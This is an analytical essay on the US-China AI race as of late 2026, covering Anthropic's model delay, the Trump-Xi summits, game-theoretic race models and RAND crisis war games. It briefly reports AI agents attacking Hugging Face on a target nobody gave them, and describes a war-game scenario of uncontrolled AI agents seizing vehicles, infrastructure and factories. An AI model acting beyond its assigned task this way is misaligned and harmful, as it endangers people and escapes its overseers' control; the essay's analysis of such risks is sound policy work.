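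Anthropic could delay without losing its lead because Claude Fable 5.2 was top of the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese models were some months behind. A six-week delay uses up about a quarter of a six-month lead, but all of a six-week one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". By that standard, Anthropic would probably not have delayed if a Chinese laboratory had been level with it.

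But other American companies had much the same lead over China and behaved differently. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, and OpenAI released two in mid-November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development, so the companies may have differed more in their actions than in their statements. A national lead was evidently not enough to make every company slow down, and each of them also had American competitors close behind it.

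The timing does not suggest that a growing lead caused the caution either. In May, when the gap was wider, Anthropic emphasized defending the lead. It called for a slowdown in September, after many people had come to think the gap had shrunk to weeks. Amodei's stated reasons were the speed of AI research and the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's caution seems to have been prompted by a sense of danger, though the lead made it possible.

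The delay was also small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), estimated that the step would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which is about 5–7% of six weeks. A step that delays progress so little doesn't require much of a lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly estimated that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with an American advantage in computing power of about ten to one. If these estimates are right, fear of China is a poor reason to refuse small safety measures. The estimates are much less relevant to a slowdown of a year or two, which would use up most of any lead the United States is likely to have.

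### What the May and September summits produced

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to further talks. Moonshot did not release Kimi K3 until July, so the Chinese gain did not start the talks, though the events of July gave the two governments more to discuss. That month, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to work with other countries to control how fast AI automates AI research. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed using the talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI and to prepare ways of verifying them.

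The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, expected no treaty from the September dialogue, which Bessent was to lead for the United States. It still wanted the two sides to share their fears of losing control of AI and to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development. One sign that China might listen was a call by the head of its Ministry of State Security, reported by ABC News, for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

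Xi came to Washington on 24 September for a three-day summit. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. CBS News saw no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

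The agents that attacked Hugging Face chose a target that nobody had given them. If American agents did the same to a Chinese bank or power company, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the US government, and a quick explanation through an incident channel could prevent retaliation. The channel cannot make the explanation believable, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. It will work better if the two countries can share technical evidence.

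The announced results included no limit on the pace of AI development and no way to verify one. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) credits the meeting with launching a bilateral dialogue on AI but lists technology competition among the questions the meeting left unresolved. The two leaders thus agreed on what to do after an accident, which requires neither country to give up an advantage, whereas limits on training or chips would have required at least one of them to do so.

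Washington and Beijing seem to have added little to the September hotline by the end of November. When Amodei praised the White House's diplomacy with China in his second essay, he still cited the hotline as its achievement. The summit also did not stop Washington from adopting its rule on rented chips in November.

Trump's position softened somewhat during the autumn. In mid-September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins". On 29 September he and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*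 (November 2026).

Taken literally, Trump's condition would permit quite strict rules. The United States was ahead in November, so a rule that delayed its companies by a month or two would have left them level with China at worst. His administration chose much lighter measures. In early December the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Neither step requires a company to delay a model, so they don't show how much of the American lead Trump would give up for safety.

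## What models of a race predict when the gap changes

Amodei's case for a slowdown assumed that a country with a long lead can take the time to be careful. Several researchers have modeled versions of this idea mathematically. Their models leave out most of politics and differ on whether a narrowing gap is dangerous, but they show which assumptions would make it so.

### The leader's choice of safety

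Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Precautions make a disaster less likely but slow a team down. Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. Three quantities then decide the outcome:

- *D*, the lead, is how much more capable the leader is than the follower.
- *s*, the safety level, is the chance that the winner's AI avoids disaster. It runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
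- *e*, the enmity, is how bad it is for a team if its rival wins safely. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely, and 0 if either team causes a disaster.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing. If it chooses *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − *D* to the follower. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore prefers to lose as long as

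*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, which is the formula in the paper.

With an enmity of 0.8, a leader who is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower then gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 from losing and could get no more by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would get 0.12 from losing but almost 0.2 from overtaking, so it would overtake. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 87.5%.

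Both teams are worse off when the gap narrows in this way. The follower is more capable, but its expected payoff falls from 0.1 to 0.025 because the leader now takes much greater risks. To do better than it did when it was 0.4 behind, the follower would have to pass the leader and build a lead of more than 0.08.

Halving the enmity has the same effect on safety as doubling the lead. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.8, either change raises the safety level from 0.125 to 0.25. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging their projects.

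The model assumes that both teams feel the same enmity, but its derivation uses only the follower's. How safely an American team in the lead can proceed therefore depends on how much China fears an American victory. This complicates Amodei's plan to protect the lead with chip controls. If the controls doubled the American lead but also doubled China's enmity, the safety level would not change.

In this model, the lead is the amount of safety the follower would have to give up to draw level, so converting it into months requires knowing how long full precautions take. If they took two years, a three-month lead would be 0.125, and with an enmity of 0.8 the safety level would be about 0.16. If they took three months, the same lead would allow complete safety. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two of safety research would greatly reduce the danger, which is closer to the first case. People who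 agree about the length of the gap can therefore disagree about whether it leaves enough time to be careful.

The percentages are not forecasts, because in reality some precautions take no time and a team that is slightly ahead does not always win. The relevant competitor may also be in the same country, since American rivals are much closer behind the leading American companies than any Chinese company is.

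### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. They let each team draw its capability at random between zero and some maximum. A low maximum means that cutting safety matters more than skill, and a high one means the reverse. With two teams and an enmity of 0.8, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Maximum capability 0.8 | Maximum capability 2 |
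|---|---|---|
| Nothing about either team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 70% | 27% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 35% |

In both columns, teams are safest when they do not know where they stand in the race. Such a team only slightly improves its chance of winning by cutting safety a little. When two teams know they are nearly level, each can expect a small cut to decide the race, so both keep cutting to get ahead. Full information can also reveal a wide lead, which lets the leader be more careful. But safety cannot rise above 1, so beyond a certain point a wider lead does not increase it.

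When skill matters most, as in the right-hand column, teams are safer when each knows only its own capability than when each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams also take large risks if they are close in capability.

American and Chinese laboratories now know a good deal about each other, because anyone can test a released AI model and several organisations publish rankings. In this model of a race, news that the gap has shrunk to weeks could make AI more dangerous. But hiding the gap makes agreements harder to reach, and secrecy can lead a state to imagine a gap that doesn't exist, as American ignorance of Soviet forces did with the missile gap of the 1950s.

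### Luck and desperate followers

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. In their model a higher score improves a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee it:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score)).

A higher value of *m*, the race's decisiveness, makes the leading state more likely to win. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5 and 88% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches *D*/*e* (at most 1), as in the older model, and the follower's approaches (1 − *e*) times the leader's level.

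More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of both states' capabilities was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was higher. Openness is therefore most useful early, when nobody knows which approach will work.

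Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States then spent heavily and tested one in 1945, although some of its scientists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. AI may be going through a similar change. Rendall and colleagues note that many experts now expect AGI within a decade. Laboratories also improve their models largely by methods they already know. If governments conclude that extra effort will reliably bring success, the race becomes more decisive.

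Their other examples are less convincing. They treat the American missile build-up as the behaviour of a state that thought it was behind and could not see its rival's capability. The United States was actually ahead, so the case shows the effect of a wrong estimate more than of private information. South Africa fits better. It had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race, because its rivals did not know how far behind they were.

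In both models described so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption and find that the danger grows if the loser's tests are risky too, because each state then gets less protection from its own caution. Their assumption is probably more realistic for AI, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had won the race.

A wider gap may also be more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy risky technologies. In that model, a follower that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, waits until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related result by Stafford and others in which a larger gap between bitter enemies raises the risk. A state far behind and terrified of losing may decide that a gamble is its only chance. If so, a lead of 12 to 24 months, which Anthropic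 presented as the better scenario for 2028, would make the leader's project safer but might make China's more reckless.

The gap also affects whether rivals can make a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the winner's rewards are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A follower that has nearly caught up presumably has too much to give up, while a leader far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries.

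By contrast, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that the case for a truce is strongest when the two sides are evenly matched. They compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel. If each country values dominance at 10, today's balance of power at 6 and being dominated at 0, each should prefer a truce unless its chance of winning is above 60%. Both will therefore accept a truce only if each has between a 40% and 60% chance of winning.

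This is compatible with the finding that close races are dangerous, because the two teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot negotiate. A narrowing gap can make either a disaster or an agreement more likely, depending on whether each side can check that the other has stopped. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory at the frontier, so that both countries would get the most powerful AI at about the same time. They also accept that a race may have "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last. A leader in such a race would work harder as its lead grew, which is the opposite of what Amodei hopes.

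### When racing is the best reply

The one-shot game in Root's RAND paper, which ends in mutual sabotage, is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Another RAND paper shows how far such results depend on the size of the shared danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country chooses the faster pace, both pay a cost *c* for the added risk of catastrophe. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances of being first, but a country that holds back while its rival races has only a chance *x*. Racing is the best choice whatever the rival does if

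(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left-hand side is what a country gains by racing alone, before it counts the risk. As an illustration, let *A* be 10, *B* be 4 and *x* be 0.3, which makes this gain 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| What the countries do | If *c* is 1 | If *c* is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 7 | 7 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 7.2 | 6.2 |
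| Both race | 6 | 5 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 4.8 | 3.8 |

If the cost is 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both countries race even though both would prefer mutual restraint. If the cost is 2, it becomes Jervis's Stag Hunt, in which each country does best by making the same choice it expects the other to make.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. People want to race because they think superintelligence would give decisive military power. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if it would, a race would also risk war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects decisive power but ignores those risks. It does not prove that cooperation is stable, because decisive power would increase both the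 gain from winning and the shared harm, and the outcome depends on which increases more.

Abraham and colleagues assume that the full cost falls on everyone as soon as one country races, so racing is always the best reply to a racing rival. If a second racer added to the danger, restraint could be the better reply. With the numbers above, the second racer would have to add more than 1.2 to the cost.

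Repetition can help or hurt. In ordinary repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. But AGI would end the game, and with it the threat. Abraham and colleagues therefore let AGI arrive in each round with a fixed probability *q*, while the countries collect smaller benefits from ordinary AI in the meantime. If countries must stick to one pace, mutual restraint is stable when

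*q* / (1 − *q*) × (gain from racing alone − *c*) < extra interim benefit of mutual restraint.

In the example with a cost of 1, the gain from racing exceeds the cost by 0.2. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the interim benefit of restraint needs to be only about 0.02. The required benefit rises to 0.2 at a 50% chance and 1.8 at 90%. Countries will therefore find it easier to agree on restraint while AGI seems far away, but they will also have the least reason to hurry then. The condition also requires restraint to be more beneficial than racing before AGI arrives, and companies that earn more by releasing models quickly may doubt that it is.

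Root finds that competition gets worse when the game is repeated, when an AGI breakthrough might produce "wonder weapons", and when a first strike is possible. If each side fears that the other will strike before a breakthrough, waiting becomes more dangerous for both. In Root's last model, shared risks such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others accumulate over time and could create the conditions for cooperation to limit that spread. The two RAND papers reach different conclusions about repetition, but in both, a large enough common danger can change which game the states are playing.

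### Is China racing to build AGI?

All these models assume that both sides want to reach the same goal first. The leading American companies clearly do. Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60 hours a week to win the AGI race, according to Abraham and colleagues. The US government has been less consistent, as its approval of chip sales to China shows.

The strongest argument that China is racing comes from the Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington think tank. Chinese local governments began pilot projects on AGI in 2020, and by April 2025 Shanghai had classified AGI's subfields. That month Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The foundation argues that China's emphasis on practical uses is consistent with an interest in AGI, because useful products bring in money and political support, while frontier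 research leads towards AGI that China would control itself.

The heads of the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) have said their mission is to reach AGI by building larger language models, according to the American policy journal American Affairs. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI too.

The other side's best evidence is how China uses its resources. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Kyle Chan argues that Chinese developers are competing on other measures: they want to make models more efficient, get people and businesses to use them, and put AI into physical products such as robots. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that this reflects both Beijing's priorities and a shortage of chips and capital. He said the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything depended on computing power and AGI.

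Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips supports Chan's argument. A government that expected AGI within a few years and wanted to build it first would be very unlikely to refuse chips that its own companies wanted. The refusal fits the Jamestown Foundation's idea of a self-reliant path to AGI only if Chinese leaders think they have many years.

The official statements are weaker evidence than they look. Xi was speaking about AI in general, and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, which today's chatbots already are. CNAS based its mixed verdict on four ways of interpreting Chinese policy, and left open whether AGI would ever become the guiding aim of China's AI community. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, goes further, calling the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated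 actors".

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is too broad if it covers companies, given what the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu have said. For the Chinese government, the evidence favours Chan's view. Several of China's best laboratories are trying to build AGI, but Beijing does not seem to be organising the country around building it first. This could change quickly. China's restraint is partly due to a shortage of chips, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do if they had plenty.

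People in China also disagree about how to reach AGI. Supporters of "embodied AI", which the country's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan mentions, tend to think that larger language models will not get there and that AI must learn through robots and vehicles. If they are right, China's work on robots could be a different route to AGI. The two countries may also not recognise when one of them has won. CNAS warns that AGI might arrive gradually, without a moment anyone can observe, whereas the models above all have a definite finish.

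### How a mistaken belief could start a race

A false belief that China is racing could make itself true. In the RAND example with a cost of 2, both countries like mutual restraint best. Putting those payoffs into Jervis's formula shows that a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than

(gain from racing alone) / *c* = 1.2 / 2 = 60%.

Suppose that China is not racing, but American officials put the chance that it is at 50%, so they speed up. Chinese officials would have held back, but they now see that the United States is racing, and their best reply is to race too. The Americans conclude that they were right, and nothing in China's later behaviour reveals their mistake. Each country ends up with 5 instead of 7.

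A country also loses by trusting a rival that is racing, because it gets 3.8 when it could have had 5 by racing too. In general, a false alarm lowers each country's payoff by *c*, and misplaced trust lowers the trusting country's payoff by the gain from racing alone. In a Stag Hunt *c* is larger, so the false alarm is the worse mistake. People who think the danger from AI is small, or the winner's advantage enormous, will conclude that misplaced trust is worse.

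Rendall and colleagues list three things that could go wrong if the United States provoked China into racing: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, or humans might lose control of AI altogether. Extreme enmity makes losing control more likely. They quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind was unacceptable, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". In *Racing to the Precipice*, that attitude corresponds to an enmity of 1 or more.

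In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues accept that AGI might reduce misperception and help monitor arms control agreements. But those benefits would come only after AGI existed, so they would not prevent mistakes made before then.

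A race can outlast its original reason, as the race to build the atomic bomb did. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, but Germany never came close to building one. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. The project was still taking unnecessary risks when it was clear that Germany would lose the war, according to a history that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite.

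## What officials choose in role-played crises when China pulls ahead

A president hears from officials who disagree about how much an AI lead is worth and how dangerous the technology is. Role-played crises bring out those disagreements, which mathematical models leave out by treating each state as a single player that knows its own payoffs. Organisers tell a group of current or former officials and analysts that China has made an advance in AI, and record what they recommend.

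RAND has run hundreds of such simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. In the one most directly about a Chinese gain, players disagreed mainly about whether the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage and whether AGI was more dangerous than falling behind China.

### A two-hour meeting of the National Security Council

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercises RAND calls "Day After AGI" games. Ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, in which cabinet members and other senior officials prepare advice for the president. Each player represents the interests of an office, such as the Treasury, but need not imitate the person who holds it. A facilitator plays the national security adviser.

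The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players advise the president again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their earlier choices. The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

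Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs to look for the judgements that decisions depended on, the abilities players wished the government had, and the plans they thought it should have prepared. This method is better at finding gaps in American preparations than at measuring how many people would choose each policy. Girven, who works on the series, described its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". In the series' first year or so, RAND ran 52 two-hour exercises with nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, or an average of about 13 players per exercise.

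China gains an advantage in only some of the scenarios, such as Cyber Surprise, in which it suddenly fields a superior cyber system. Others deal with rogue AI agents or mass unemployment. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption, in which players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than existing safety nets could cope.

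Many of the players have never held government office. Smith and colleagues list who took part in the four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
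| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

About a third of the players had government experience, and only in the last group did everyone have it. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI or might have to, and for others who had shown an interest in the subject. A real committee would probably include more people who had barely thought about AGI and might dismiss the whole briefing.

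### Two Moonshots

Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to a Chinese breakthrough. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. The players first heard from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

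The Chinese budget in this scenario is about half of what five large American technology companies invested in 2025, so the deadline is more alarming than the money. China never gets ahead in the scenario. The players respond to a Chinese plan and then to an American claim of success, much as the American government in the 1980s responded to Japan's Fifth Generation project before Japan had built anything. So their choices are better evidence about the fear of falling behind than about what officials would do if China had already won.

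Players had trouble judging whether anyone could build AGI in 12 months and whether the American company had really done so. The company had an obvious reason to exaggerate, since it wanted help. Players therefore wanted the government to have its own experts who could quickly check such claims, and a settled way of working with the companies that build advanced AI.

Players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some proposed giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. In 2025 the US government was already trying to build data centres and power supplies faster, without any Chinese crash programme. So it is hard to tell whether the Chinese threat persuaded players to recommend looser energy rules or gave them another reason for something they already wanted.

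Players disagreed most clearly over measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. How seriously they took these measures depended on what they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain. Predd and colleagues found that players who believed in a first-mover advantage argued for a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players wanted to know whether such an advantage would last, but nobody in the exercise could tell them.

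The players also disagreed about safety. Those who thought falling behind China was a greater threat than AI's dangers to humanity wanted to hinder the Chinese programme or speed up the American one. Those more concerned about AI's dangers were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an entente, a limited understanding between rivals.

In Abraham and colleagues' race model, these two beliefs correspond to the gain from racing alone and the shared cost of added risk. In the earlier example, a cost of 2 outweighed a gain of 1.2, so mutual restraint was stable. A player who thinks winning is worth twice as much will put the gain at 2.4 and want to race despite the same danger. Two officials can therefore agree about how dangerous AGI is and still give the president opposite advice.

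How players defined AGI also affected how much time they thought they had. Some definitions require only human-level ability, while others stress that AGI could rapidly become superhuman. An official with the second kind in mind may think the government has weeks to act, while one who expects businesses to adopt AGI gradually, as they adopted earlier computers, can leave the response to the usual committees.

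RAND did not assign these beliefs to the players, so the exercise can't show that the beliefs caused the recommendations. A player who already distrusted China may have found it easier to believe that an advantage would last. But the players' reasoning makes sense, and if they meant it, evidence about how long an AI lead lasts could influence American policy as much as evidence about China's intentions.

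### When nobody knows who attacked

A government may have to decide how to treat China before it knows what China has done. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, someone has taken over self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The players do not know who is responsible. In all four runs they discussed who the most likely attacker was, and Smith and colleagues found that their answer determined almost everything else.

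| Suspected attacker | What players thought the United States should do |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act before China can move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| AI agents that nobody controls | Cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading |

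Players saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking for its close help. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and had begun to take over factories. A government that had spent that week threatening China would then urgently need its cooperation.

Players also said they would favour more aggressive and more preventive measures if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. This is a dangerous form of the security dilemma, because the pressure to act comes from uncertainty and would be just as strong if China were innocent. Some players suggested steps that would help no matter who was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised,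 and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Chinese progress would make the problem worse, although the scenario does not depend on a Chinese lead. When only American laboratories can build agents capable of such an attack, investigators have few suspects. As Chinese models catch up, investigators have more trouble telling a rogue American agent from a deliberate Chinese operation.

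### Who plays China?

Nobody plays China in Two Moonshots or Robot Insurgency, and RAND writes both turns in advance, so the Chinese programme does not change if the players threaten Beijing or offer it a deal. The exercises can therefore show what Americans might do first, but they cannot produce a spiral in which each side reacts to the other.

Other organisers have included an opponent, as in a game run by CSIS in which an AI agent called Red Kraken played China. The two sides distributed tokens among ten targets, five of them traditional, such as ports, railways and airports, and five involving AI, such as the manipulation of sensors. To win at a target, a side needed at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The American team spread its defences widely, while Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. Trains and planes kept running.

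An AI opponent is useful for finding weak points in a defence, but it is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders would want to do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with language models in a fictional American-Chinese crisis. The models made many of the same choices as the experts but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected the models' answers.

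In longer games about an AI race, people play China, the companies and sometimes the AI systems themselves. All sides tend to hoard researchers and computing power. The Chinese side has generally handled AI risks more consistently than the American side, where elections can interrupt policy. This may reflect how the players imagine China more than how China would act. Players' choices also depend on their instructions. Organisers of one game told the player acting for China to regard both human extinction and American dominance in AI as unacceptable. Those instructions give the player good reason to seek a deal early, which an instruction to win at any cost would not.

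Chinese participants can behave in ways that Americans playing China would not think of. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a crisis simulation from the 2010s with an American and a Chinese team. The Americans moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting this to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team was deeply alarmed because it thought the carrier was now harder to hit and in an ideal position to launch attacks.

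American restraint in AI could cause a misunderstanding similar to the one in Swaine's example, which didn't involve AI. Anthropic withheld Mythos as a precaution, for example, but Chinese officials still feared it. If an exercise has only American players, they may conclude that withholding a model is safe and reassuring.

Exercises with American allies are also of limited help here. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. These players were closer to real decision-makers than most of those in Robot Insurgency. But they practised dealing with AI accidents and misuse, so the exercises don't show how their governments would respond if China or the United States pulled ahead.

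### How much six groups can show

Players in the same room influence one another, so the six runs of Two Moonshots are closer to six observations than to 60 or 90 independent opinions. Even a unanimous result would have left doubt, because if only 61% of such groups favoured a response, six groups picked at random would still all recommend it about one time in 20 (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). RAND invited players for their experience and interest rather than at random, and they disagreed within the exercises. The results are good evidence that informed Americans hold both views, but they only weakly indicate which view would win in a real crisis.

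The exercises also lack a comparison group. Every group playing a scenario gets essentially the same briefing, so nobody can say what the players would have recommended without the Chinese programme. RAND could give half of its groups a version of Two Moonshots that leaves out the first turn and contains only the American company's claim. If those groups also wanted to relax energy rules and invest more, China would not be the reason. They might also be more willing to slow down.

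The prepared options probably influence the results too, because a player with two hours and a list of choices is likely to pick from the list. Real officials have more time to invent alternatives, but they also face lobbyists, courts, allies and other departments, as in the dispute over rented chips. An exercise in which everyone works towards a joint recommendation may make the government look more capable of quick action than it is.

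A role-playing official also loses nothing by being wrong. This could make players bolder, since no one will die if they provoke China, or more willing to compromise, since no opponent will call them weak. Without evidence from real crises, it is hard to say which effect is stronger. Members of Congress answer to real voters, but they too were only practising when they weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks at CSIS in July 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

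Officials have sometimes been unwilling to accept good warnings from war games they commissioned. In September 1964 senior American officials took part in Sigma II, a war game about Vietnam in which bombing North Vietnam failed to break its will to fight. The United States began a sustained bombing campaign the following March and got much the same result. Sigma II had a team that played the Communist side and could respond to American moves, but Two Moonshots has no such opposing team.

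In autumn 2026 the American government combined an incident channel with tighter rules on rented chips. This matched part of the advice from players who argued for countering China and part of the advice from those who argued for an understanding. A government can pursue both approaches for a while, particularly when different departments run them.

### Does the description of the threat change opinions?

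Unlike the games, survey experiments have a comparison group. Researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of the same situation, so if the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the descriptions must have caused the difference. The respondents are usually ordinary citizens rather than members of the National Security Council, though they elect the people who appoint its members.

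*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, includes an early experiment of this kind, conducted in a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. All respondents read that analysts thought an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some read only that, while others also read one of three short articles. One argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, another warned that a race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third combined that warning with an appeal to humanity's common interests.

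Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and military investment. Those who favored one policy were barely more likely to oppose the other (the correlation between their answers was −0.05). People who had read the warning about war agreed significantly more with cooperation than with military investment. How politicians describe the race may therefore affect which policy people prefer, even though most people do not see the two as alternatives.

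The experiment could have missed modest effects. If the respondents were split into four equal groups, each had about 500 people, and chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to 6 percentage points between two groups of that size. The respondents also answered four years before ChatGPT and the American chip controls. A warning about Chinese AI might now affect people more if they have used a Chinese model, or less if they have heard such warnings many times.

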